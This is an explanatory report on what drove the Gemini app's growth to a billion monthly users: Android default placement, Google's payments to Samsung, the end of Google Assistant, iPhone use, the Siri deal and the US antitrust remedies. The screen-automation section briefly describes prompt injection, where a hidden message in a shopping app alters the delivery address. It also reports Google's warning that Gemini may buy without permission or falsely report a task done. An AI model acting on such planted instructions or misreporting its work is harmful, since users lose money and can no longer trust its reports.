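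Pichai did not claim that Gemini 3 had brought new people to the app either. He said that "engagement per user" was significantly higher, especially since the launch. He also said that Gemini 3 Pro had processed three times as many tokens a day as the model before it, but developers use the model too, so that figure is not specific to the app. Gemini 3 may still have raised the monthly total by bringing occasional users back more often.

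The app's growth in the summer of 2026 is further evidence that growth doesn't depend on having the best model. The app went from over 900 million users to over a billion while Google's next flagship model was late and, as Hürriyet Daily News noted, rivals were releasing models that many people considered stronger. In October 2026, Google decided to remove its better models from free accounts. Once Google publishes a more exact user total, the effect of that decision on growth could be another test of how much model quality matters.

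Google also gave away its paid AI Pro plan for limited periods. During 2025 it offered the plan to university students in several countries and, from the end of October, to customers of Jio, an Indian phone company. The Jio offer began after Google had announced 650 million users, so it can't explain the rise to that number. It could have contributed to the next hundred million, since Jio has hundreds of millions of customers.

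The offers' contribution to this growth is unknown. Pichai did not mention either of them in his remarks on the results for the third and fourth quarters of 2025. The offers could raise the monthly total only by attracting new users or bringing occasional users back. A student who already used the free version would get higher limits with AI Pro but would not add to the total.

### Video, Daily Brief and Gemini Spark

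Gemini app users had generated more than 230 million videos with Google's Veo 3 model by October 2025, according to Pichai, and more than 150 million songs with its Lyria 3 music model by April 2026, according to Google. These figures don't show how many people came to the app because of the video and music tools.

The evidence for Omni, a newer model that Google added to the app on 19 May 2026, is a little closer to a count of people. Pichai said in July that the number of daily users making videos in the app had risen by 40% since the launch, but he did not give the number itself. If a million people a day had been making videos before, the increase would be 400,000 people, less than 1% of the 50 million users that the app added between the May and July announcements. Many of the new video makers were probably using Gemini already.

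Daily Brief, the morning digest, and Gemini Spark, the agent for longer jobs, also date from May 2026. The app already had more than 900 million users by then, so these features can have contributed only to the last part of the growth. IANS's *Gemini App Reaches 950 Million Users* (2026) nevertheless reported that Pichai had credited such features with fuelling the app's rapid growth, and displayed the claim as a quotation from him.

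In his published remarks, Pichai gave the totals and then added that "users love new agentic features like Daily Brief" and Spark, but he did not say that either one caused the growth. Spark in particular is an unlikely cause because so few people could use it at first.

### Why the dates can't separate features from default placement

Google was making Gemini the default assistant on more phones throughout this period, which makes it harder to attribute a rise in users to the launch that came before it. If a new image tool and a new batch of phones arrive in the same month, the monthly total reflects only their combined effect.

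Nano Banana and the preinstalled app also strengthen each other's effect. Someone in Indonesia who sees a friend's figurine picture online can make one within a minute if Gemini is already on the phone, whereas they would first have to download a rival's tool. That person might have ignored the assistant for another year without Nano Banana, or looked at the picture and moved on without the preinstalled app, so it makes little sense to attribute such a user entirely to one cause.

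Better data could still give a useful estimate. Google could compare phones that received Gemini as the default assistant in different months and see how many of their owners used it before and after the change. It could also publish the growth in users on iPhones, where Gemini was not the default, around the launch of Nano Banana and compare it with the growth on Android. Its August announcement gave an iPhone total but no earlier figure, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

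## How Android phones bring people to Gemini

Someone who buys a new Android phone can start using Gemini without looking for it. On most models, it opens when the owner holds down the power button or says "Hey Google". Both used to open Google Assistant, which Google began removing from older phones in September 2026. The removal began more than three weeks after Google announced Gemini's billion monthly users, so it can't have contributed to the August total. But Google had been gradually moving people from Assistant to Gemini for two and a half years, which could have added a great deal.

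### What the buyer of a new phone finds

The Gemini app comes "pre-downloaded on certain devices", according to Google, and owners of other phones can get it from the Play Store. On Android, Gemini depends on the Google app, which is best known for its search box and is already on most phones. Google says this app hosts Gemini even for people who download Gemini separately. Gemini also uses the Google app's permissions, so an owner who has let the Google app use the microphone, contacts or location has given Gemini the same access.

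Setup screens vary between phone makers. Most people sign in to a Google Account during setup because the Play Store requires one. The Gemini app for Android also requires an account. Google asks for consent to use Voice Match, which learns the owner's voice for hands-free requests. Buyers can finish setup without choosing an assistant because the phone maker has already chosen one.

After that, users can open Gemini by long-pressing the power button, the method Google's guide for new users lists first, or by tapping the app's icon. Saying "Hey Google" opens Gemini on devices where it is available and Google Assistant on the others, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant*. The same phrase can therefore open Gemini on someone's phone and Google Assistant on their speaker.

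### What happened on older phones

Until September 2026, people who had moved to Gemini could go back by choosing "Switch to Google Assistant" in the Gemini app's account menu. Google first planned to end Google Assistant on phones by the end of 2025 but later extended the deadline into 2026. In August it emailed the remaining users to say it would start removing access on 4 September, Li reported in *Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September*. The removal might take a few weeks to reach everyone. After that, affected users could not use Google Assistant or switch back to it on a phone, tablet or paired device.

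The removal did take place. On 28 September, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026) described it as apparently "widely rolling out". A day later, *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* (Simons, 2026) reported that the option to switch back had disappeared from three phones, made by Samsung, Poco and vivo, after an update to a test version of the Google app. Some Reddit users had noticed the same thing. These spot checks don't show how many phones were affected, but they fit the schedule in Google's email.

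Google has probably removed Google Assistant from watches too, but there is less evidence for this. Google's email covered watches that run Wear OS, its smartwatch system. Simons listed watches among the affected devices but described checks only on phones.

People who had done nothing by September still had a voice assistant, but "Hey Google" now opened Gemini. Google carried over some of their preferences and history. In most countries, Google checks a person's recent calls and messages from Google Assistant to work out who they want to contact. It may also copy up to 90 days of requests such as "Send a message to Sasha" into the person's Gemini history.

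Google limited the change to phones that have at least 2 GB of memory, run Android 9 or later, and are in one of the more than 200 countries where Gemini is available. It also excluded phones with Android Go, a light version of Android for cheap devices. These limits leave out many of the oldest and cheapest phones. Google Assistant still runs on phones with Android 8 or older.

Some users were unhappy with the change. Simons cited Reddit users who had found Google Assistant more reliable for controlling lights and other home devices and running routines, which are sets of actions started by one command. Google Assistant could also carry out some commands offline, which the Gemini app can't. Google concedes that simple requests may take longer with Gemini because it runs on larger models. It also says people were more successful with Gemini in side-by-side tests, but gives no figures.

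Google is replacing its old assistant at a different pace on each type of device.

| Device | When Gemini replaces Google Assistant |
|---|---|
| Phones and tablets | From 4 September 2026, over several weeks |
| Watches and headphones | Same schedule, through the paired phone |
| Android Auto | Same schedule |
| Cars with Google built in | Gemini began to arrive by June 2026; Google Assistant continued after 4 September |
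| Home speakers and displays | Optional since autumn 2025; Google Assistant ends on 2 August 2027 |

The June date for cars comes from Ubergizmo's *Gemini AI Officially Rolls Out To Android Automotive* (2026). Android Automotive is the system that runs on the car's own computer. The date for speakers comes from a Google forum post quoted in Schenck's *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (2026).

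Google says in that post that Gemini will be "available across all devices", although Schenck expected problems on some older ones. In *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, Grush (2026) described the choice as upgrading to Gemini or moving to newer hardware. The home version may not affect the Gemini app's total, since Google doesn't include home speakers in its list of Gemini apps.

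### Switching Gemini off

Android's "digital assistant app" setting lets the owner choose another installed assistant, such as Perplexity, or none. Samsung and Google Pixel phones also let the owner make a long press of the power button open the power-off menu again. The names and locations of these settings vary, and someone who keeps opening Gemini by accident has to know they exist to change them.

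Turning off "Keep activity" stops Google from adding new chats to the user's history, but it doesn't turn off Gemini. Google still stores each chat for 72 hours, and Gemini can still make calls and send messages from the phone. Deleting the Gemini app may not remove the assistant either, because the Google app hosts it.

### What Google pays phone makers

A phone's maker decides which assistant the power button opens, and Google has paid at least one maker to choose Gemini. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice president who handles partnerships with device makers, described the deal in April 2025, at the same court hearings where Gemini's early user numbers came out. He testified that Google had been paying Samsung since January to preinstall Gemini, under a contract that was to run for at least two years.

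Under the agreement, Google paid Samsung a fixed monthly sum for each device with Gemini preinstalled and a share of the Gemini app's advertising revenue. A lawyer for the Justice Department called the fixed payments "enormous", but the amount did not become public.

Google owes Samsung the fixed sum even if the phone's owner never uses Gemini, while the advertising share depends on people using the app and on Google selling ads there. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads, so the fixed sum was probably worth much more to Samsung at first.

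The payments suggest that Google didn't expect enough Samsung owners to find Gemini by themselves. Google may also have wanted to keep rivals out of the same place, since Fitzgerald testified that Microsoft and Perplexity had made offers to Samsung too. Either way, companies that know the market well thought it was worth paying to be on the phone from the start.

Samsung had earlier turned down Google's plan for a single main assistant and kept developing its own, Bixby. But on the Galaxy S25, which went on sale in February 2025, holding the side button opened Gemini instead of Bixby. The S25 launched during the app's fastest period of growth, between October 2024 and March 2025. However, one line of expensive phones, on sale for less than two months of that period, can explain only a small part of the rise. Phones that people already owned must have contributed much more.

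Less is known about other phone makers. Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, testified that Motorola's contract with Google prevented it from making Perplexity the default assistant on its phones. The court has since restricted such exclusive agreements, though Google can still pay for placement.

Motorola now has arrangements with more than one AI company. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* that Motorola's new flagship phone, the signature 27, would have Google's most advanced Gemini features. Some of Motorola's cheaper moto g phones are getting a lock-screen AI answer service from the advertising company Taboola. A phone maker can put different companies' AI services in different places on a phone.

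### Screen automation

On some recent phones, Gemini can also operate other apps. Google calls this screen automation and began releasing it in March 2026. If someone asks for a pizza, Gemini opens a delivery app, finds the dish and puts it in the cart by tapping and scrolling as a person would. Google describes the process in its help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*:

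1. The owner asks for something, by voice or in writing, and Gemini may ask for more details.
2. If Gemini can do the job through a direct connection to the app, it does so. Otherwise it makes a plan, which the owner may have to confirm.
3. Gemini opens the app on a virtual phone, which runs in the background on the real one.
4. The owner can watch, take control or stop the task at any time.
5. The owner completes the last step, such as placing the order.

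The app runs on the phone, but Google's servers work out where to scroll, tap and type, as 9to5Google explained in *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits*. Each task therefore costs Google money, which may be why it limits requests. In March, free users could make 5 requests a day, while subscribers could make 12 to 120, depending on their plan.

In *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) tested task automation with Zomato, an Indian food delivery app. Gemini got past an unrelated screen about dark mode, found the restaurant and the dish, chose the right portion and added a free dessert. It then left the payment to him. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) tried Gemini for groceries, food orders and rides, and found the experience imperfect but futuristic.

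Gemini can't do this in every app. Google sends phones a list of permitted apps, and each entry includes a digital certificate so that only the official version of the app will work. Siddiqui found 114 apps on the list on 12 November, eight more than two days earlier, and another 20 in a test version of Android. The list included Zomato but not its competitor Swiggy. Google had spoken of "more than 40" apps in the summer, but the two numbers aren't comparable because the list includes apps that Gemini can't yet operate, such as Microsoft Word and Outlook.

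The feature also reaches few phones. In June, according to its help page, Google limited it to three Pixel 10 models and Samsung's Galaxy S26 series, and to adults in the United States and South Korea who used English and a personal Google Account. The Pixels didn't qualify in South Korea. On 10 November, Google extended the feature to the United Kingdom, India and Japan. Rijo reported that it works there for adults with a Pixel 10, Pixel 11 or Galaxy S26. Google is still testing the feature with the public as a beta.

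The phone's owner is responsible for what Gemini does, and Google tells people to supervise it closely and not to use the feature in emergencies or for tasks that involve sensitive information. Gemini should pause when an app needs a password or payment details, and before it completes a purchase. But Google warns that Gemini may buy something without permission, tap the wrong button or report that it has finished when it hasn't.

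Another risk is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in material it will read. For instance, a message inside a shopping app could make Gemini change the delivery address. Google has added safeguards but says they don't protect against every risk. Gemini also takes screenshots while it works, and human reviewers look at them if "Keep activity" is on.

Screen automation can account for very few of Gemini's one billion monthly users, because it worked only on recent premium phones in two countries when Google announced the total in August. It could have a greater effect on how often people use Gemini, since many people order food or a taxi every week.

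### How much of the billion came by default?

Google has not said how many people first used Gemini through the power button or "Hey Google". Google Assistant's earlier use gives a rough idea of how many there could be. By 2020, Assistant was available on more than a billion devices, and more than 500 million people used it each month. Many of them were already used to asking their phone to set a timer or make a call.

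If most of those people had moved to Gemini by August 2026, they could make up close to half of the billion without ever deciding to try a chatbot. This assumes Google counts spoken commands as use of the app. The 500 million also included people who used only speakers or televisions, and the figure is six years old. Some of the rest would have downloaded Gemini anyway. Half is therefore a possibility rather than an estimate, but default placement could account for hundreds of millions of users.

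The same figures also show that making an assistant the default doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Google Assistant had about half as many monthly users as devices, even though it came with most of them. The comparison is imperfect because one person may own a phone, a speaker and a television. Bixby is a clearer example because Samsung gave it a button on its best phones for years and then made a long press of that button open Gemini.

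There is also evidence from web search. In its 2024 ruling against Google, the court found that Bing handled about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, while Google handled about 90% of searches overall. Bing's share is higher in Edge partly because people who dislike Bing have switched to another browser. When Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine in Firefox for Americans in 2014, many users switched back to Google, and Mozilla made Google the default again three years later.

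People search the web every day, so a default search engine only has to capture searches they would make anyway. Most phone owners have no similar habit of talking to an assistant. Making Gemini the default assistant is therefore likely to have the most effect on people who regularly used Google Assistant, because Gemini takes over requests they were already making. It also makes Gemini easy for everyone else to try, but they need another reason to keep using it.

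An app can have many monthly users even if few of them return often. If Gemini were the default on two billion phones and each owner had a 1 in 100 chance of using it on any given day, about 26% of owners would use it at least once in thirty days. That would be 520 million monthly users, but only 20 million on a typical day. So defaults could have brought in a large share of Gemini's billion monthly users even if they rarely make people return.

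Gemini's daily user count has grown faster than its monthly count, probably in part because many people find it useful and return. Being the default assistant on Android phones could also have caused some of the growth, because someone who used to set a timer with Google Assistant every morning and now does so with Gemini counts as a daily user.

The September removal should make the effect easier to measure, because the remaining users had to move within weeks and could not switch back. Google has not yet published a total exact enough to show a change.

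## Use on iPhones, the web and other Google services

iPhones come with Siri, Apple's own voice assistant, and their owners have to download the Gemini app if they want it. Google's figure of more than 100 million active users on iOS is therefore the best available sign of how many people use Gemini when it isn't preinstalled.

### What the iPhone figure suggests

Counterpoint Research analysts Pathak and Chauhan (2026) estimated in *Active Installed Base* that nearly one in four smartphones in use worldwide is an iPhone. Only about one in ten Gemini users is on iOS. Gemini users are therefore less likely than smartphone users overall to be on an iPhone.

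More than a billion iPhones are in active use, according to MacRumors' *One in Four Smartphones Are Now iPhones* (2026), so Gemini has about one iOS user for every ten iPhones. There are about three other smartphones for each iPhone. If Gemini were equally popular on those, it would have roughly 300 million users on them and 400 million across all phones.

That leaves about 600 million of the billion. Some use Gemini only on computers, and the rest must be extra users on Android phones, where Gemini is usually the default assistant. This is consistent with default placement having added hundreds of millions of users, but calculating the number would require knowing how many people use Gemini only on computers.

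The difference may also have causes other than default placement. Google released the iPhone app on 14 November 2024, nine months after the Android app, as Marquardt (2024) announced in *The Gemini app is now available on iPhone*. iPhone owners may also be more likely to use another chatbot. Google hasn't said whether its iOS figure includes iPads or people who open gemini.google.com in an iPhone browser.

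More than 100 million is still a large number for an app that people have to download. PYMNTS cited a report that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had 56 million monthly app users worldwide in May 2026. Gemini would have a substantial audience even if Google had no influence over any phone.

### Does Google have any distribution on iPhones?

The Next Web called the iOS total the strongest number in the August announcement because Google "owns no distribution at all" on that system, and wrote that those users "went and got" the app. It is right that the app isn't preinstalled on iPhones, but Google has several other ways to reach iPhone owners.

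Google's other apps are its most important way of bringing people to the Gemini app. When the app came to the iPhone, people could already use Gemini through the Google app, so Google could invite those users to the new one.

Google also began adding Gemini to Chrome on iPhones and iPads in the United States in December 2025. A Gemini icon replaced the Google Lens logo in the address bar for people who were signed in and used Chrome in English (MacRumors, *Google Rolls Out Gemini AI for Chrome on iPhone and iPad*, 2025). T3's *iPhone owners getting one of Google's best features built into Chrome* described the button as a substitute for the system-level Gemini on Android phones.

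Google also runs promotions that don't depend on the type of phone. In August 2026 it offered eligible college students around the world a free year of one of its AI plans, according to its *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026). That offer came too late to account for many of the billion monthly users, but Google had made similar offers to students in several countries in 2025.

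All these routes still take some effort. An iPhone owner has to install Chrome before seeing its Gemini button, and a student has to sign up for the free plan. The iOS figure is therefore good evidence that people choose Gemini, but it doesn't show that they found it without Google's help.

### The other nine tenths

The remaining 900 million users include both Android users and the many people who use Gemini in a browser on a computer. Google has not published a total for either Android or the web.

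The groups also overlap. Suppose 100 million people use Gemini on iOS, 600 million on Android and 400 million on computers. That adds up to 1.1 billion, but if 100 million people used it on two kinds of device, the app would have only one billion users. Even an exact Android total would not show how many people use Gemini only on the web.

The marketing site Click Vision cites estimates of close to 500 million downloads on Android and iOS combined, about half the number of monthly users. Preinstalled copies and website visits do not normally count as downloads, so the gap suggests that at least half of the users reached Gemini in one of those two ways, if the estimates are roughly right. However, the estimates come from different sources, and Click Vision dates the Android app's launch to May 2024, three months too late.

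Click Vision also cites an estimate from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, that Gemini's traffic grew by 157% between April and September 2025. Google's count of monthly Gemini users rose by about 86% between March and October 2025, so web visits seem to have grown faster than users. New people may have come to the website, or the same people may have visited it more often.

### The web and computer versions

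The web version, at gemini.google.com, is the oldest, since Gemini began as a website called Bard. It requires no installation, so people can use it on a work computer or a borrowed laptop where they may not be able to install an app.

Google released an app for Windows in April 2026 and one for Macs a day later, Engadget's *Google unleashes a native Gemini app for the Mac* reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had already offered Mac apps for some time, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Native Gemini AI App for Mac* (2026). Google's Mac app is free, requires macOS 15 or later, and has to be downloaded from Google.

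In Gemini's Mac app, pressing Option and Space opens a small chat window over whatever the person is doing. Pressing both Command keys shares the window in front, so Gemini can answer questions about it. Bithrey found in *Google Gemini is now available on macOS* that the main window is identical to the website. Google's *Gemini for macOS* explains that chats and memory carry over between devices signed in to the same account. The app therefore probably did more to make Gemini easier to reach for existing users than to bring in new ones.

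Google says "power users" on Macs send requests about twice as often as people do on "other surfaces". PYMNTS and The Next Web wrongly applied the claim to all Mac users. Google didn't say how it defines a power user, how many there are, or whether it compared them with power users or all users on the other surfaces.

The comparison group makes a big difference. Power users send more requests than average by definition, so it would be unremarkable if those on Macs sent twice as many as everyone else. The figure would be more informative if Google was comparing them with power users on phones and the web, because it would mean that heavy users are especially active on Macs.

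Even then, it would not show that the Mac app makes people use Gemini more. People who download a separate app and learn its shortcuts probably liked Gemini already, and someone who works at a Mac all day has more reasons to ask for help than someone checking a phone. Google would have to compare the same people's use of Gemini before and after they installed the app to measure its effect.

### Chrome, Gmail and Docs

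Gemini in Chrome is a chat assistant inside the browser. It can summarise the open page, compare information across several tabs and draft an email without the user leaving the page. Google brought it to computers in the United Kingdom in July 2026 and planned to add iPhones there a month later (Dsilva, 2026, *We’re expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K.*). In August it also began rolling out to Chrome on Android.

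Gemini in Chrome may introduce people to the Gemini app, but it can also replace it. Someone who wants a summary of a long article no longer needs to copy the article into gemini.google.com. Google has not published how many people move from one to the other, or said whether the billion includes people who use Gemini only in Chrome.

Gmail and Google Docs have their own Gemini features, such as drafting a speech in a document. In May 2026, Google presented Docs Live, which helps people write documents through spoken conversation, Cai (2026) reported for Reuters. People can use these features without opening the Gemini app. Google has separate teams for the app and for Gemini in Gmail, according to *How Google is starting to win the AI race*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*.

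Using Gemini in Gmail and Docs probably doesn't count toward the app's one billion monthly users, however many people use it there.

Gmail and Docs can still lead people to the app through their employers and universities, many of which buy both as part of Google Workspace, a package of office software. Google's *Now available* (2026) announced the Mac app to these customers on the day of its release. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas then told its staff and students about it in *The Gemini Desktop App is Now Available for Mac*, which included a download link and said that all university email accounts could use the app. This IT notice could lead someone there to start using the app on a Mac, without an Android phone.

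### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Far more people encounter Gemini models in Google Search than in the app. Google's latest figure for AI Overviews, from May 2026, is more than 2.5 billion monthly users. Its latest for AI Mode, which Pichai gave on a call with investors in July, is more than one billion. The Gemini app's total of one billion excludes both.

The totals also reflect different kinds of use. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that people can't opt out of seeing AI Overviews. Someone who looks up a cake recipe and scrolls past the summary may therefore not have intended to use AI. People in AI Mode are more likely to want a conversation, which makes them more like users of the Gemini app.

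That similarity may limit how many people Search sends to the app. A person who can ask follow-up questions in AI Mode has less reason to open a separate chatbot. The two products also share some of Google's best models. Rijo reported that subscribers to the higher plans can use Gemini 4 Argon in both. Google is now preparing to let AI agents in Search carry out tasks such as bookings and purchases, which would make Search even more like the app.

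The separate totals may soon be harder to interpret. *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes AI Overviews and AI Mode as merging with ordinary Search into one product. If someone reads a summary and then asks a follow-up question on the same page, it is no longer obvious which of the two they have used.

### Siri and the Gemini models

The Gemini models have also reached the iPhone through Siri. On 12 January 2026, Google and Apple announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base its next generation of AI models on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple's models power Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that includes Siri.

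The agreement is not exclusive, according to a source cited by TechBriefly (2026), and Apple tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic before choosing Google. The companies did not disclose the price, but earlier reports estimated that Apple would pay about $1 billion.

Apple presented its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, at its developer conference in June 2026. At a press event the same day, Craig Federighi, who led the Siri team, discussed Apple's work with Google (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). Apple released the new Siri to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September (AppleInsider, 2026, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*). *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026) says that the assistant runs on five models built from Gemini and that Apple has left the European Union out of the release.

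Campus Technology's *Apple and Google Strike AI Deal to Bring Gemini Models to Siri* (2026) called the agreement a "distribution win" for Google on the iPhone. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that it would "bake Gemini into virtually all of the world's phones". Both descriptions make sense only if "Gemini" means the models rather than the app.

People can use Siri without the Gemini app or a Google Account, and their Siri conversations don't appear in their Gemini history. Apple and Google also said in January that Apple Intelligence would keep running on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing AI requests on servers. Google would therefore have no ordinary record of these people as Gemini app users. The new Siri also came out more than a month after Google announced its billion users, so it can't have contributed to that total.

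Another difference from Google's deal with Samsung is that Apple reportedly pays Google for technology to use in its own assistant.

Apple's new Siri app opens with Siri and lets users switch quickly to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). So although Google supplied the models behind Siri, users can also reach OpenAI's chatbot in the app.

The new Siri may compete with the Gemini app. Bhutani (2026) tested the two as rivals in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* and was impressed by Siri. If iPhone owners can use Siri for what they would have downloaded Gemini to do, Google could earn more from Apple while its own app gains fewer users.

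## Court orders and regulations on how Gemini is distributed

A US federal court has restricted Google's contracts with phone makers, mobile carriers and browser companies for distributing Gemini. EU regulators have ordered Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has. A separate EU law defines what a monthly user is.

### How a case about search came to cover Gemini

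The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over how it distributed its search engine. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text ads that appear with search results. The violation was in the contracts that made Google the exclusive default on browsers and phones, for which it paid more than $26 billion a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Having the most popular search engine was not itself illegal.

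On Android, a phone maker could license a set of Google apps for free if it also preinstalled Google Search and Chrome. Under separate contracts, Google shared advertising revenue with phone makers and carriers that promoted Search and Chrome. Mehta found that such deals deprived rivals of the searches they needed to improve. A search engine learns from what people type and click, so more use makes it better and brings in more ad revenue. Google could then spend some of that revenue on its next default contracts.

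AI chatbots barely featured in the 2023 trial, but they were central to the hearings on remedies in 2025. An Apple executive testified that AI companies might pose a greater threat to Google in the coming years than its existing search rivals. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that, without remedies, Google would use its advantage in search to stifle competition in generative AI.

Mehta largely agreed. He saw chatbots that look things up in a search index as possible competitors to Google Search because they do a similar job. He also saw a risk that Google would use the same contracts to promote its own chatbot. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), he repeated his September 2025 aim of ensuring that "Google's dominance in search does not carry over into the GenAI space".

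US courts can forbid a company that has broken antitrust law from doing the same kind of thing with another product. Mehta relied on that power, so his reasoning doesn't require Gemini to be a monopoly.

The two sides disagreed about which AI products the order should cover. The government's definition would have included anything that uses generative AI, while Google proposed a few narrow categories. Mehta chose products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from publicly available information. That covers the Gemini app but not the AI features in Gmail or Google Photos.

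He also defined a "device" as a smartphone, tablet, laptop or desktop computer, but excluded those that run ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops. The restrictions on devices therefore don't apply to cars, watches or televisions, where Google also offers Gemini.

### What Google may and may not do

Mehta decided on the main remedies on 2 September 2025 and issued detailed orders on 5 December. Most of them took effect on 3 February 2026 and last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. The table lists the main rules for Gemini from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025). These rules apply only in the United States.

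| Practice | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Paying a phone maker to preinstall Gemini | Yes, in contracts of up to one year |
| Licensing the Play Store, or any other Google app, only to phone makers that preinstall Gemini | No |
| Paying a phone maker or carrier on condition that it keeps rival chatbots off its phones | No |
| Paying for Google Search on a phone on condition that Gemini is on it too | No |
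| Paying for Gemini on one phone on condition that it is also on another | No |
| Paying Apple to make Gemini the default in one feature, such as Siri | Yes, for up to one year, if Apple can promote rivals and the payment doesn't depend on its other features |
| Supplying Gemini and Google Search in a single software package | Yes, if the phone maker can disable whichever it hasn't licensed |

The rules treat each phone as a separate device, even when two are the same model. In principle, Samsung could sell some Galaxy S25 phones with Gemini as the paid default and others with a rival, and Google couldn't make its payment for the first group depend on what Samsung does with the second.

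Under the last rule in the table, Google can keep Gemini inside the Google app, but it must let phone makers that want Google Search without Gemini turn Gemini off.

Google can still pay for placement because Mehta rejected a complete ban on payments, at least for now. He was concerned that a ban would deprive phone makers and browser companies of income they rely on, and that their products might become worse or more expensive. He acknowledged that these companies would have a reason to stay with Google because it could pay more, and expressed the "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors for distribution" in AI. He also declined to make Google sell Chrome or to require a screen where people choose a search engine.

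Google still has a large advantage. It can't pay Samsung to keep ChatGPT off a phone, but it can apparently still outbid OpenAI to be the one assistant that the power button opens. The deals expire every year, so OpenAI can bid again, but it would still need enough money to outbid Google.

Google wanted longer contracts that its partners could leave each year without a penalty, and argued that this would give them more choice. The government replied that Google could discourage them from leaving by raising its payments every year. Mehta chose a fixed end date. He had found earlier that Google's partners usually renewed their contracts without seriously considering an alternative, and he wanted competitors to know when they could next bid.

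Google's contract with Samsung was to run for at least two years, which is longer than the new limit. The judgment also forbids Google to maintain contracts that exceed it, so the company presumably had to shorten or replace this one for phones sold in the United States. The limit may not apply to Google's multi-year agreement with Apple over Siri, which covers models rather than the Gemini app.

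Google also asked for looser rules on AI than on search. Its draft would have let it refuse Google Maps to a phone maker that didn't distribute Gemini. Google argued that neither Maps nor Gemini was a monopoly, and that Microsoft attached similar conditions to its assistant, Copilot. Mehta called the proposal "self-defeating". He wrote that Google had produced no evidence about Microsoft's contracts, and that the remedy was meant to let others compete rather than to keep Google level with Microsoft.

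Another dispute was about unwritten conditions. Google wanted the court to ban only agreements with an express condition. Mehta pointed out that Google could then refuse to license the Play Store to a company that wouldn't preinstall its other products, which would have the same effect. He banned the conditions whether or not they are written down.

The judgment also helps rival chatbots directly. Google must give "qualified competitors" parts of its search index and some data about how people search. It must also supply them with search results for five years, covering up to 40% of their US queries in the first year and a smaller share later. AI companies can qualify if they plan to compete with search engines, and Mehta named OpenAI as one that should have no trouble staying qualified. Better search results could make ChatGPT more useful, but they don't get it installed on phones. Google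 doesn't have to share its trained language models or supply results for queries that software generates.

### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. In May 2026, Google asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the whole ruling. It mainly argues that Apple and the browser company Mozilla chose Google's search engine because it was the best and earned them the most money. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quoted its position in October: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws."

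Google argues that nobody accuses it of monopolising chatbots, which "did not even exist" when it signed the disputed contracts. It cites evidence from the remedies hearings that OpenAI reported a market share of about 85%. It also says AI companies are succeeding without "any need to free-ride on Google's success", according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026).

This part of the appeal is mainly about sharing search data and results with AI companies. The U.S. Department of Justice points out that Google itself proposed extending the limits on its contracts to AI. The rules about preinstalling Gemini might therefore survive if Google won only on AI. If the court overturned the finding that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, those rules would presumably be thrown out with the rest of the judgment.

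Both sides also rely on the Microsoft antitrust case of the early 2000s. The court ordered Microsoft to share technical information with makers of server software, although such software had played no part in the violation. The government sees this as a precedent for helping a new kind of competitor. Google replies that the court helped only products resembling the software that Microsoft had illegally held back, and that Google never blocked a chatbot that could have helped other search engines compete.

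OpenAI's lead is a reasonable argument against treating Gemini as dominant, but the figure is from the spring 2025 hearings, before most of Gemini's growth. That growth may make little difference to the appeal because appeals courts normally rely on the evidence the trial court had.

The government wants the appeals court to reconsider a ban on Google's payments for default placement. It argues that Mehta weighed the harm to phone makers before deciding whether his remedies would restore competition without a ban. It says a 1961 Supreme Court decision requires a judge to find a remedy that works first, and to consider harm to other companies only when choosing between effective remedies. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, state enforcers say that without a ban Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive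 conduct".

Mehta cited a study that found banning the payments would significantly reduce Google's market share but leave consumers worse off, because most of them currently prefer Google. The government responds that the study wasn't designed to measure the long-term benefits of more competition.

A government victory wouldn't immediately stop Google from paying for Gemini's placement, because the department has asked the appeals court to send the question back to Mehta. The department also describes the payments as "search-related", which may not include payments for Gemini alone.

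Some critics want tougher remedies. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) argued that the courts had found Google guilty of serious offences but left it with the means to repeat them. His article also covers a separate advertising technology case, in which another judge had just declined to break up part of Google's business. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

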